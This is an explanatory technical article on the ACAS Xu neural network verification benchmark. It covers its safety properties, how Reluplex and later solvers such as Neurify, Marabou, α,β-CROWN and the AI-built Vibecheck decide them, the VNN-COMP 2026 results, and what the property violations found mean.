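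Property 3 is even stranger, because the aircraft it describes meet in less than a second. They approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more from at most 1,800 ft. In that time a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 ft sideways. If vertical separation is already lost (τ = 0), an NMAC occurs whatever the network advises. If τ is five seconds or more and both aircraft fly straight on, they pass while still vertically separated and are more than 7,000 ft apart when that separation is lost. In the networks for those values of τ, advising COC would violate the property without causing an NMAC. The three networks that Katz and colleagues left out are the ones where COC is most natural, because no turn is under way and vertical separation will last for at least another minute.

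Property 3 cannot distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones, but it is still a fair test of consistency, because a network that advises COC in the middle of an alerting region has probably learned that region badly.

### From ten properties to 186 instances

Katz and colleagues put their program, the 45 networks and the experiments online, so anyone with a new verification method could run it on the same problems and compare running times. By 2019 the properties had become a standard set. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) tested a new way of splitting up input regions on what they called the "ACAS benchmark verification tasks". In more recent descriptions, CAISAR calls ACAS Xu a "de facto benchmark", and VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial from a research group at Vanderbilt University, calls it "the canonical benchmark". Boniol and colleagues describe the 45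 networks as the most widely used reference implementation in the literature.

CAISAR attributes this popularity to the small number of inputs and their clear meaning. For image classifiers, the usual alternative, verifiers typically prove *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to one picture do not change its label. Proving this does not require knowing the right label. Katz and colleagues ran 25 such checks on one of the ACAS Xu networks, at five points and five distances, but these never became part of the benchmark. The ten properties instead specify what the output should be over deliberately chosen input regions. When the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) began in 2020, most of its problems involved image classifiers, and its organisers singled out ACAS Xu as the exception.

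At first, each research group had to translate the properties into its own program's input language. Since 2021 the competition has required a common format for properties, VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file sets bounds on the inputs and lists inequalities between the outputs. For property 3, one line is `(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))`, the first of the four inequalities above. The file describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means the property holds.

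The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, and programs differed slightly in what they accepted. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second version has been released with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. The new version can also express properties that involve more than one network.

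The competition's ACAS Xu set has 186 *instances*, each consisting of one property, one network and a time limit. It pairs each of properties 1 to 4 with all 45 networks, for 180 instances, and each of properties 5 to 10 with one network. The set has stayed the same since 2021, including the limit of 116 seconds per instance. This limit keeps the total time just under the six hours the rules allow.

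The set has 15 more instances than the 171 pairs in *Reluplex*. Nine of the extra instances apply property 2 to the networks whose previous advisory is COC. The other six apply properties 3 and 4 to the three networks that the original study left out. MathWorks finds that these three are the only networks that violate property 3.

Such violations are not a problem for the competition, because it ranks the solvers rather than the networks. A solver earns ten points for either a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2026 the organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples. They run the network on the submitted input, which must now lie exactly within the property's region. Previously they had allowed a small tolerance, which could make a true property look false.

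The ACAS Xu networks are now tiny by the competition's standards. One of the image classifiers has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Ladner and colleagues still list ACAS Xu in the regular track for 2026, which is limited to problems that at least half of the participants voted to include.

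## How Reluplex decides a property

Reluplex takes a network and the negation of a property, and searches for a counterexample. For property 3, the negation consists of the input ranges and four inequalities. The name combines ReLU with simplex, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, which Katz and colleagues extended to handle ReLUs.

### Why ReLUs make the problem hard

A ReLU is *active* when it passes its input on and *inactive* when it returns zero. Once a solver fixes the state of every ReLU, simplex can quickly check the property for those states. But an ACAS Xu network has 2^300 possible combinations of states, about 2 × 10^90, which is far too many to try in turn.

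Most of these combinations never occur, because a network with few inputs cannot produce them. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) bounds the number of regions in which a network is linear. The bound grows in proportion to n^(hd), where n is the number of nodes per hidden layer, h the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, n^(hd) is 50^30, or about 10^51, which is far below 2^300 but still far too many to enumerate. The paper also shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do much better than enumeration in the worst case.

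Katz and colleagues proved NP-completeness by turning a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. No known algorithm solves all such puzzles quickly. In the network, each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. A clause with the terms p, q and r becomes

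1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

which equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses, and the verifier has to determine whether the sum can equal the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, so the proof must also rule out values such as 0.5. The original construction tried to do this by computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small number ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that this excludes no value between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, for example, x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. They use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ instead, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also fill a gap in the other half of the proof, so the result still holds.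 In addition, they show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

Sälzer and Lange also find that the difficulty disappears if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. In practice, then, the difficulty depends on how many ReLUs a solver has to check in both states, and Reluplex is designed to keep that number small.

### Simplex with temporary errors

Simplex gives every variable a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. It also keeps a list of equations, each with a single variable on the left. All values start at zero, which satisfies the equations but may break some of the bounds.

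Simplex then corrects one variable at a time. If a variable on the right-hand side is out of bounds, simplex changes its value and recalculates the variables on the left. If a left-hand variable is out of bounds, simplex cannot change it directly, so it first *pivots*, rearranging the equation to swap this variable with one on the right that can still change within its bounds. The search ends with a solution when every value is within its bounds, or with a proof that none exists when a left-hand variable is out of bounds and no right-hand variable can change in a direction that would help.

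A ReLU is not a linear equation, so Reluplex represents it with two variables, its input b and its output f. At first it treats them as unrelated, except that f cannot be negative. Once all the bounds hold, it looks for a pair in which f differs from ReLU(b) and repairs it by changing one value to match the other. If a repair pushes another variable out of bounds, Reluplex goes back to simplex. When all the bounds and ReLUs are satisfied, the values describe a real run of the network and the search ends.

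### A worked example

Katz and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a network that has one input x, two hidden nodes and one output y:

- b₁ = x
- b₂ = −x
- y = f₁ + f₂

The output, y, is the absolute value of x. The paper describes y as always equal to x, which is true only if x is not negative. The task is to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is between 0.5 and 1.

Reluplex adds a variable for the error in each equation, and all three errors must be zero:

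- a₁ = b₁ − x
- a₂ = b₂ + x
- a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂

The search then runs as follows.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ = 0.5 |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not ReLU(b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ = 0.5 |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ = 0.5 |
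| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

Raising f₁ requires a pivot. The error a₃ is on the left of its equation, so Reluplex rewrites the equation as f₁ = y − f₂ − a₃. Setting a₃ back to zero then raises f₁ to 0.5. Every variable is now within its bounds, so ordinary simplex would stop. But the first ReLU has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, so Reluplex repairs it by raising b₁. The last two steps pass this change on to x and then to the second hidden node.

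The result is x = 0.5, and the network does output 0.5 for that input. Reluplex found it without considering the active and inactive cases separately.

### Tightening bounds and splitting cases

Proving that no solution exists usually depends on bounds. Suppose that x can be anywhere from −1 to 1 in the same network, and the task is to find an output between 1.5 and 2. Both b₁ and b₂ lie between −1 and 1, so f₁ and f₂ lie between 0 and 1. They can add up to 1.5 or more only if each is at least 0.5, so both ReLUs must be active. The first ReLU then requires x to be at least 0.5, and the second requires x to be at most −0.5. No input can satisfy both conditions, so the property has no solution.

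Reluplex tightens bounds in this way throughout the search. After every pivot it updates the bounds of one of the variables involved, and every few thousand pivots it goes through all the equations. Simplex programs usually do this sparingly because it takes time. It is worthwhile in Reluplex because the solver does not have to split any ReLU whose state the bounds determine.

Sometimes the bounds leave both states possible, as in the example if x ranges from −1 to 1 and the output only has to be between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex then tries repairs, and splits a ReLU only after repairing the same pair five times. It first solves the case with the ReLU active and, if that has no solution, the case with it inactive. In the example, making the first ReLU active requires x to be at least 0, which makes the second inactive, so one split determines both. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found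 that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often determined all the others.

The limit of five came from experiments, but any fixed limit ensures that the search ends. In the worst case, Reluplex splits every ReLU and is left with ordinary simplex problems that it can solve, so the algorithm is complete.

If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current case is impossible and the solver backs up. Often it can undo several splits at once. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth without trying their other halves.

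### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

Existing solvers could already express the problem. *SMT solvers* combine logical case analysis with arithmetic, and *mixed-integer* solvers handle linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for the state of a ReLU. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and five of these solvers on eight simple problems using two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Each problem was to find an input that made a particular output at least as large as a given value, and all eight had a solution.

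| Solver | Type | Solved | Time per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | SMT | 2 of 8 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSat | SMT | 2 of 8 | 34 min and 163 min |
| Gurobi | mixed-integer | 3 of 8 | 1 s |
| Reluplex | SMT with ReLU support | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 s |

The SMT solvers had no built-in support for ReLUs and used exact arithmetic, which is much slower than the floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three problems it solved, but according to its logs it timed out whenever it had to split cases.

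The comparison was small and did not test how well the programs prove that no solution exists. The encoding may also have put Gurobi at a disadvantage, because it used one very large constant as the limit on every ReLU, and a tight limit for each would have given the solver more information. Still, the results support Reluplex's main idea of postponing case splits. The blog post *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017), by a member of the Intel group that sponsored the work, argues that postponing splits can reduce the running time from more than a lifetime to a couple of days.

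### Results on the ten properties

Katz and colleagues then ran Reluplex on all 171 property-network pairs. Each time below is the total for the networks in that row, and each depth is the largest number of nested splits for each network, averaged over the same networks.

| Property | Result | Total time | Depth | Total splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 proved | 109.6 h | 47 | 1,522,384 |
| 1 | 4 timed out | – | – | – |
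| 2 | 1 proved | 8 min | 55 | 88,388 |
| 2 | 35 violated | 22.9 h | 44 | 284,515 |
| 3 | 42 proved | 7.8 h | 22 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 proved | 3.5 h | 21 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 proved | 5.4 h | 46 | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 proved | 50.1 h | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 timed out | – | – | – |
| 8 | 1 violated | 11.1 h | 69 | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 proved | 27.7 h | 48 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 proved | 5.5 h | 49 | 88,520 |

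In total, Reluplex reported 130 proofs and 36 violations, and it ran out of time on five pairs. The completed runs took about ten days of computing.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) found that two of the reported violations of property 2 were false, because rounding errors had produced incorrect counterexamples. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports the same problem. The corrected count is three networks that satisfy property 2 and 33 that violate it. When Reluplex was rerun for the first of these papers, most properties took 10 to 25% longer than in the original experiments, and property 7 was still unsettled after 24 hours.

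The number of splits was tiny compared with the number of possible combinations. For property 3, Reluplex needed an average of about 1,240 splits per network.

The time depended partly on the size of the input region. In a small region, the bounds determine whether many ReLUs are active or inactive before the search begins. Properties 3 and 4, which cover very small regions, averaged 11 and 5 minutes per network. Property 1 averaged 2.7 hours per proof, and property 7, which covers the whole input space, did not finish.

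The size of the region alone, however, is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. Property 5 covers an even smaller region than property 3, yet it took more than five hours on its one network, an average of about 80 minutes for each of its four queries. Some combinations of network and region are evidently much harder than others of similar size.

### Robustness around single points

Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex for their 25 local robustness checks. Each tested whether the best advisory at a point stays the same when every input changes by at most δ, with δ from 0.01 to 0.1. If δ applies to the rescaled inputs, as seems likely, a δ of 0.1 corresponds to about 6,000 ft of distance or 36° of angle.

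Reluplex proved robustness at all five points for δ up to 0.025. At 0.05 and above, it found counterexamples at two points and proved the other three robust up to 0.1. Each counterexample took less than 20 minutes to find. Proofs became much slower as δ grew. At the fifth point, the time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to 221 seconds at 0.025, 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1.

These results don't apply to other points. A network is *globally* robust if moving any input by δ changes the scores by no more than a set amount. To check this, the solver needs two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input, which doubles the number of ReLUs. It also has to search the whole input space, where the bounds fix few of the ReLUs as active or inactive. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a companion paper, reports that Reluplex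 could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

### What Reluplex made possible in 2017

Earlier neural network verifiers could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden nodes in a single layer. Other methods covered larger networks by simplifying the problem. Some considered only regions so small that every ReLU stayed in one state, and others checked a finite set of points and assumed that the property also held between them. Reluplex handled 300 ReLUs in six layers without these simplifications and reached an answer for most of the ACAS Xu properties. This showed that complete verification was feasible on a network designed for a real task.

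Reluplex's main limitation was its running time. Engineers could tolerate spending fifty hours once to check one property of one network, but they would have to repeat the check after every retraining. A network with many more inputs or layers could take far longer. The prototype also accepted only fully connected networks with ReLUs, although Katz and colleagues expected the method to work for other functions made of linear pieces. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the approach to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

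## How checking the properties went from days to seconds

Reluplex took days on the ACAS Xu properties because it ran simplex over hundreds of variables in every case it examined. Later solvers replaced most of that work with bounds computed in a single pass through the network. In 2026, three solvers settled every ACAS Xu instance in the annual competition, most within a few seconds.

### Intervals and input splitting

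Interval arithmetic is the way to bound a network that takes the least computation. The solver starts with the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each node could take. These ranges are often wider than necessary, because the method treats two nodes as independent even when both depend on the same input.

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

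y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

and the claim that y never exceeds 0.6. The claim is true, because y stays at 0 until x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Interval arithmetic puts the first ReLU between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so its upper bound on y is 1. No input reaches that value. The first ReLU equals 1 only at x = 1, where the second equals 0.5.

Splitting the input range into parts tightens the bound. For x below 0, both ReLUs return 0. For x between 0 and 0.5, the second ReLU returns 0 and y is at most 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, the upper bound is still 1, and this range has to be split by repeated halving into four smaller parts before all the bounds drop below 0.6.

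ReluVal, the solver introduced in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, avoids many of these cuts by carrying formulas as well as numbers through the network. When x is between 0.5 and 1, both ReLUs are active, so the formulas combine to y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is at most 0.5. If a ReLU could be in either state, ReluVal replaces its formula with a plain interval. If the final bound is too loose to settle the property, ReluVal splits the range of one input in half and tries again on each half. In smaller regions more ReLUs stay in one state, so ReluVal can keep more of the formulas.

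Input splitting suits ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs. Halving the range of each input once gives 32 smaller regions, whereas doing the same for every pixel of a 28-by-28 image would give 2^784. The regions are also independent, so a computer can check many at the same time.

ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than the solver-based methods of the time. On property 5, Reluplex took 23,213 seconds (about six and a half hours) and ReluVal took 217.

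### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

ReluVal loses precision whenever it drops a formula. Its successor Neurify, described in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, keeps a formula by enclosing the undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

- ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l);
- ReLU(z) ≥ s·z, for any slope s from 0 to 1.

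In the example, the first ReLU is therefore at most (x + 1)/2, and the second is at least s(x − 0.5). Together they give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2s(x − 0.5)

How tight this bound is depends on s. With s = 0 the largest possible value is 1, and with s = 1 it is 3, which is worse than the bound from plain intervals. Neurify gives both lines the same slope, here s = 0.25, so the x terms cancel, leaving y ≤ 0.75.

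That is still above 0.6, so the solver splits the range at x = 0. On the left, y is 0. On the right, the first ReLU is exactly x and the slope for the second becomes 0.5. The bound there is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which proves the claim.

| Method | Upper bound on y before splitting | Parts needed to prove y ≤ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1 | 6 |
| Symbolic intervals | 1 | 3 |
| Two lines per ReLU | 0.75 | 2 |

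The savings multiply from layer to layer in a network with 300 ReLUs. Neurify took 21 seconds on property 5, a tenth of ReluVal's time. Across the ACAS Xu properties, it was about 20 times faster than ReluVal on average and up to 5,000 times faster than Reluplex.

### Marabou and exact sets

Many of the researchers behind Reluplex also built its successor, Marabou (2019). Marabou keeps simplex and still splits ReLUs late, but it adds symbolic bounds and can divide the input region among several processors. It also accepts other piecewise-linear functions. The 186-instance benchmark includes checks of properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, a practice that Ladner and colleagues trace to the paper that introduced Marabou.

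Two other solvers, nnenum from Stony Brook University and NNV from Vanderbilt University, can compute a network's outputs exactly. They represent a region as a *star set*, which consists of a centre, a list of directions and linear constraints on how far a point may lie along each direction. Passing a star set through a layer's weights changes only the centre and the directions. At a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, the solver splits the star set in two and makes the ReLU's output zero in the part where the input is negative.

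In the example, the cuts fall at x = 0 and x = 0.5. The three resulting sets give the exact range of y, from 0 to 0.5, which is enough to check any claim about its maximum. If a property fails, exact sets can also show every input that violates it, whereas most solvers return a single counterexample.

The number of sets can double at each undecided ReLU, so both solvers try faster methods first. NNV begins by testing a fixed number of sample inputs. If it finds no counterexample, it computes a loose enclosure of the outputs, then a tighter one, and computes exact sets only if neither settles the property. Likewise, nnenum combines exact sets with several levels of approximation.

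### Bounds and branching on graphics processors

The solver α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. It encloses ReLUs between lines as Neurify does, but treats the slope of each lower line as an adjustable number, the "α" in its name. Starting from any slopes, it repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction tightens the final bound. In the example, this search would find s = 0.25.

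If the best slopes do not settle the property, the solver uses *branch and bound*. It splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. It can split either the inputs or the ReLUs. Splitting a ReLU deep in the network adds a condition such as "this node's input is positive", which rarely corresponds to a simple range of the original inputs. The "β" refers to a second set of adjustable numbers, which the solver uses to include these conditions in the bounds without calling simplex.

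Computing such bounds is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast, and one GPU can process a large batch of cases at once. Simplex is much harder to run this way because each pivot depends on the one before.

The method is still improving. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to α,β-CROWN that discards the parts of a case already known to be safe. The addition cut running time by more than half on a set of control problems unrelated to ACAS Xu.

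PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses *zonotopes*, which represent every value in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so that errors with a common source can cancel. On small networks such as ACAS Xu, it can split the inputs, as ReluVal did, and on larger ones it splits ReLUs. When PyRAT runs on an ordinary processor, its bounds also allow for rounding errors.

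### The 2026 results

The competition runs every solver on Amazon's cloud service. In both 2025 and 2026, each team could choose one of three machines of equal cost: one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, one with 32 virtual processors and an A10G GPU, or one with 8 virtual processors and an older V100 GPU. In 2026, ten of the thirteen solvers ran on the A10G machine and the other three on the machine without a GPU.

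The table gives the 2026 results for the 186 ACAS Xu instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds and a 150-point penalty for a wrong answer.

| Solver | GPU machine | Proved | Violations found | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | yes | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 |
| PyRAT | yes | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 |
| Vibecheck | yes | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 |
| CORA | yes | 137 | 47 | 0 | 1,840 |
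| NeuralSAT | yes | 139 | 44 | 0 | 1,830 |
| Bright | yes | 133 | 46 | 0 | 1,790 |
| NNV | yes | 130 | 47 | 0 | 1,770 |
| nnenum | no | 139 | 44 | 1 | 1,680 |
| SobolBox | no | 115 | 42 | 0 | 1,570 |
| ACT | yes | 132 | 46 | 3 | 1,330 |
| n2v | yes | 80 | 38 | 0 | 1,180 |
| SuperSimple | no | 54 | 38 | 0 | 920 |
| Agate | yes | 85 | 0 | 46 | −6,050 |

Agate's score came from a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. ACT lost its points on properties 5, 9 and 10, which other solvers proved.

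The competition can check a counterexample by running the network, but it has no such check for a proof. It penalises a false proof only if another solver finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox takes advantage of this by sampling the network, searching for the most extreme outputs and reporting that a property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". All 115 were right, so they earned as many points as real proofs. The 139 proofs are more reliable than this suggests, because five solvers that attempt real proofs agree on all of them.

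The results also correct the count for property 2. Of the 36 networks on which Katz and colleagues checked it, two satisfy it and 34 violate it, whereas the corrections published in 2018 had implied three and 33. The proofs for the two networks that satisfy it are among the hardest in the set. PyRAT took 13 and 25 seconds to complete them, and nnenum took 67 and 68.

Properties 5 to 10, which each apply to one network, show how far running times have fallen since 2017.

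| Property | Result | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | holds | 5.4 h | 3.2 s | 5.9 s |
| 6 | holds | 50.1 h | 10.3 s | 8.4 s |
| 7 | violated | timed out | 1.8 s | 1.5 s |
| 8 | violated | 11.1 h | 1.4 s | 1.3 s |
| 9 | holds | 27.7 h | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
| 10 | holds | 5.5 h | 1.6 s | 4.6 s |

On property 7, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds. Counterexamples are now usually quick to find because many solvers look for one before they attempt a proof. A common method starts from a random input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that brings the outputs closest to a violation. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic solver, found 38 of the 47 violations this way.

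### Start-up time

These times exclude each solver's startup time, which the organisers measure on trivial networks and subtract. In 2026 it ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for ACT, with 1.7 for Vibecheck, 5.6 for α,β-CROWN and 7.5 for PyRAT. Reluplex had needed 110 hours to prove property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks. PyRAT proved it on all 45 in a little over a minute of computing, though starting the program 45 times would add more than five minutes.

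Even the corrected times include fixed overhead. NeuralSAT took between 11 and 12 seconds on most of its proofs, whether the region was large or tiny. NNV took about 18 seconds on its easiest proofs and at least 7 seconds on every counterexample. A gap of a few seconds between two solvers is therefore weak evidence of which has the better algorithm. Since 2025, the organisers have given no extra points for speed.

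### Vibecheck, a solver written by prompting an AI

Vibecheck came second overall in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months by prompting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which mostly ran the model Opus 4.8. The solver combines most of the techniques above, including zonotopes, star sets and adjustable slopes, with a GPU branch-and-bound method that its developers describe as "maybe new".

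Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 out of a possible 2,400 points across the main track's 24 problem sets, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN and 1,813.6 for PyRAT. The same university's older solver, nnenum, scored 489.3, although it entered only about half of the sets.

The competition found no false proofs from Vibecheck, though they are a risk when an AI writes code quickly. Vibecheck received no penalties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN received one and NeuralSAT received 94. One of the sets, SoundnessBench, tests for false proofs by planting counterexamples that the usual searches tend to miss, and Vibecheck solved 53 of its 60 instances without a mistake. These results are good evidence that Vibecheck's proofs are correct, but testing can miss a rare bug.

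Vibecheck's success also depended on earlier work and Bak's expertise. Its main techniques were already published, other solvers' answers were available for comparison, and Bak had developed nnenum and helps to organise the competition. Vibecheck shows that an AI agent under expert direction can now build a leading verifier from known ideas in a couple of months.

### Algorithms, hardware and tuning

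Solvers have improved, computers have become faster, and developers have had years to tune their programs to the same 186 instances. The history of property 5 helps separate these effects.

| Measured | Solver | Time on property 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Reluplex | 23,213 s |
| 2018 | ReluVal | 217 s |
| 2018 | Neurify | 21 s |
| 2026 | nnenum, 64 virtual processors | 7.1 s |
| 2026 | Vibecheck, A10G GPU | 5.9 s |
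| 2026 | PyRAT, A10G GPU | 3.2 s |

Most of the improvement came by 2018, too soon after Reluplex for better computers to explain it. Some of ReluVal's advantage may come from checking regions in parallel, but its way of splitting the problem made that easy. Parallel hardware doesn't explain the later times either. Even if Reluplex had run 64 times faster on nnenum's 64 processors, it would have needed six minutes, about 50 times as long as nnenum.

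nnenum proved all 139 true instances without a GPU, so this benchmark doesn't require one. On properties 3 and 4, which cover tiny input regions, it often finished in under 0.3 seconds, faster than the leading GPU solvers. GPUs seem to help more when a proof needs many cases. On one network, nnenum took 78 seconds to prove property 1, while PyRAT took 2 seconds with a GPU, though the two solvers also use different algorithms.

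SuperSimple's results give an idea of how much depends on splitting, because it computes bounds with adjustable slopes but never splits a problem into cases. It still settled 92 of the 186 instances. All 54 of its proofs were of properties 3 and 4. It could not prove property 1, which covers a much larger region, on any network.

The effect of tuning is harder to measure. The rules let teams choose settings for each set of problems, and NNV, for example, adapts its sequence of methods to each set. But NeuralSAT solved 183 of the 186 instances without such tuning, so a solver does not need special settings to do well.

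Newer problems based on the same networks are a better test of the solvers. The ReluSplitter set rewrites networks from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same outputs but leave more ReLUs undecided. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of its instances, NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94. α,β-CROWN also solved all 50 instances in another new set derived from ACAS Xu, while PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck 38. Some of that gap may be due to differences in support for the new file format that the set requires, but the three solvers that tie on the original instances clearly perform differently on similar ones.

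## What the property violations mean

The solvers in the 2026 competition found 47 violations, spread very unevenly over the ten properties. The breakdown below is based on the results Ladner and colleagues list for each instance.

| Property | Instances | Violated | Previous advisory and τ of the violating networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 39 | COC at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 s; weak left at every τ; weak right at every τ except 5 s; strong left at every τ except 1 s; strong right at every τ |
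| 3 | 45 | 3 | COC at 60, 80 and 100 s |
| 4 | 45 | 3 | COC at 60, 80 and 100 s |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | COC at 100 s |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | Weak left at 100 s |
| 1, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 49 | 0 | – |

Eleven of the 47 violations come from networks on which the Reluplex team never meant to check the property. They are the six violations of properties 3 and 4, and the five of property 2 where the previous advisory was COC.

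### What the networks do wrong

In property 2's region, the intruder is at least 9.2 nautical miles away and flies at no more than 36 knots, while the ownship flies at 678 knots or more. A violation means COC gets the worst of the five scores somewhere in that region, so the network issues a turn advisory there. The turn is probably unnecessary but unlikely to be dangerous, because the aircraft are at least 44 seconds apart.

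Property 7's input region includes every possible geometry, so the violation shows only that the network advises a strong turn somewhere in that region, even though vertical separation will last another 100 seconds. The intruder could be close or ten miles away.

Property 8 concerns an intruder behind and to the right, flying within 6° of the ownship's heading. The ownship is in a weak left turn, and vertical separation will again last 100 seconds. The network should advise continuing the turn or ending it, but at the counterexample it advises either tightening the turn or reversing to the right, the intruder's side. A fast intruder could gain 60,000 ft on a slow ownship in 100 seconds, so the encounter could become a conflict, but the system would issue about a hundred more advisories first.

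None of these violations is itself a collision. The encounters in which the networks fail to prevent an NMAC came from closed-loop analyses.

### A counterexample in feet and knots

Solvers return a counterexample as five normalised numbers, and reversing the normalisation gives the physical values. For example, a normalised distance of −0.3 is 1,713 ft.

Property 3 covers such a small input region that all its counterexamples describe nearly the same encounter. Twelve of the thirteen solvers found one for the network whose previous advisory is COC and whose τ is 60 seconds. In any valid counterexample, the network advises COC when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 3.4° of the ownship's nose, and on a heading within 2.4° of directly opposite the ownship's. The ownship flies at 581 to 711 knots and the intruder at 569 to 711 knots.

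COC is the sensible advisory here, even though the two aircraft are a third of a mile apart and facing each other. If both fly straight on, they will be about 19 nautical miles apart when they lose vertical separation.

The same three networks violate property 4 in much the same way. In these cases, the ownship overtakes a slower aircraft and is at least 10,000 ft ahead of it after 60 seconds. All six violations come from applying the properties too widely, and they are harmless if the estimate of τ is right.

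### The properties checked on the tables

The property's scope does not fully explain the other violations. The network may have learned the table badly, or the table itself may violate the property. Boniol and colleagues tested the second possibility by checking the properties on the tables of the finished standard.

Boniol and colleagues first encoded each table, without approximation, as a decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests. For each property, their program then searched the property's region for grid states with a forbidden advisory. If it found none, the property held. Otherwise, it returned a counterexample. They confirmed that these counterexamples were genuine violations in the original tables.

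The table below gives their results for each previous advisory. The second column shows the previous advisories for which the Reluplex team wrote the property.

| Property | Written for | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| 2 | any turn | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| 3 | all, except COC with τ of 60 s or more | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
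| 4 | same as property 3 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 5 | COC | holds | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| 6 | COC | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 7 | COC | holds | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| 8 | weak left | – | holds | – | – | – |
| 9 | weak right | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 10 | strong left | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |

Properties 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 each apply to a single previous advisory, and Boniol and colleagues' results show that all five hold on the table for that advisory. Property 5 fails only after right turns and property 7 only after weak turns, cases that the original properties do not cover. Boniol and colleagues' conclusion that several properties proved on the networks are false of the tables is therefore broader than their results support. They restrict property 8 to its previous advisory, a weak left, but do not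 restrict the other five in the same way.

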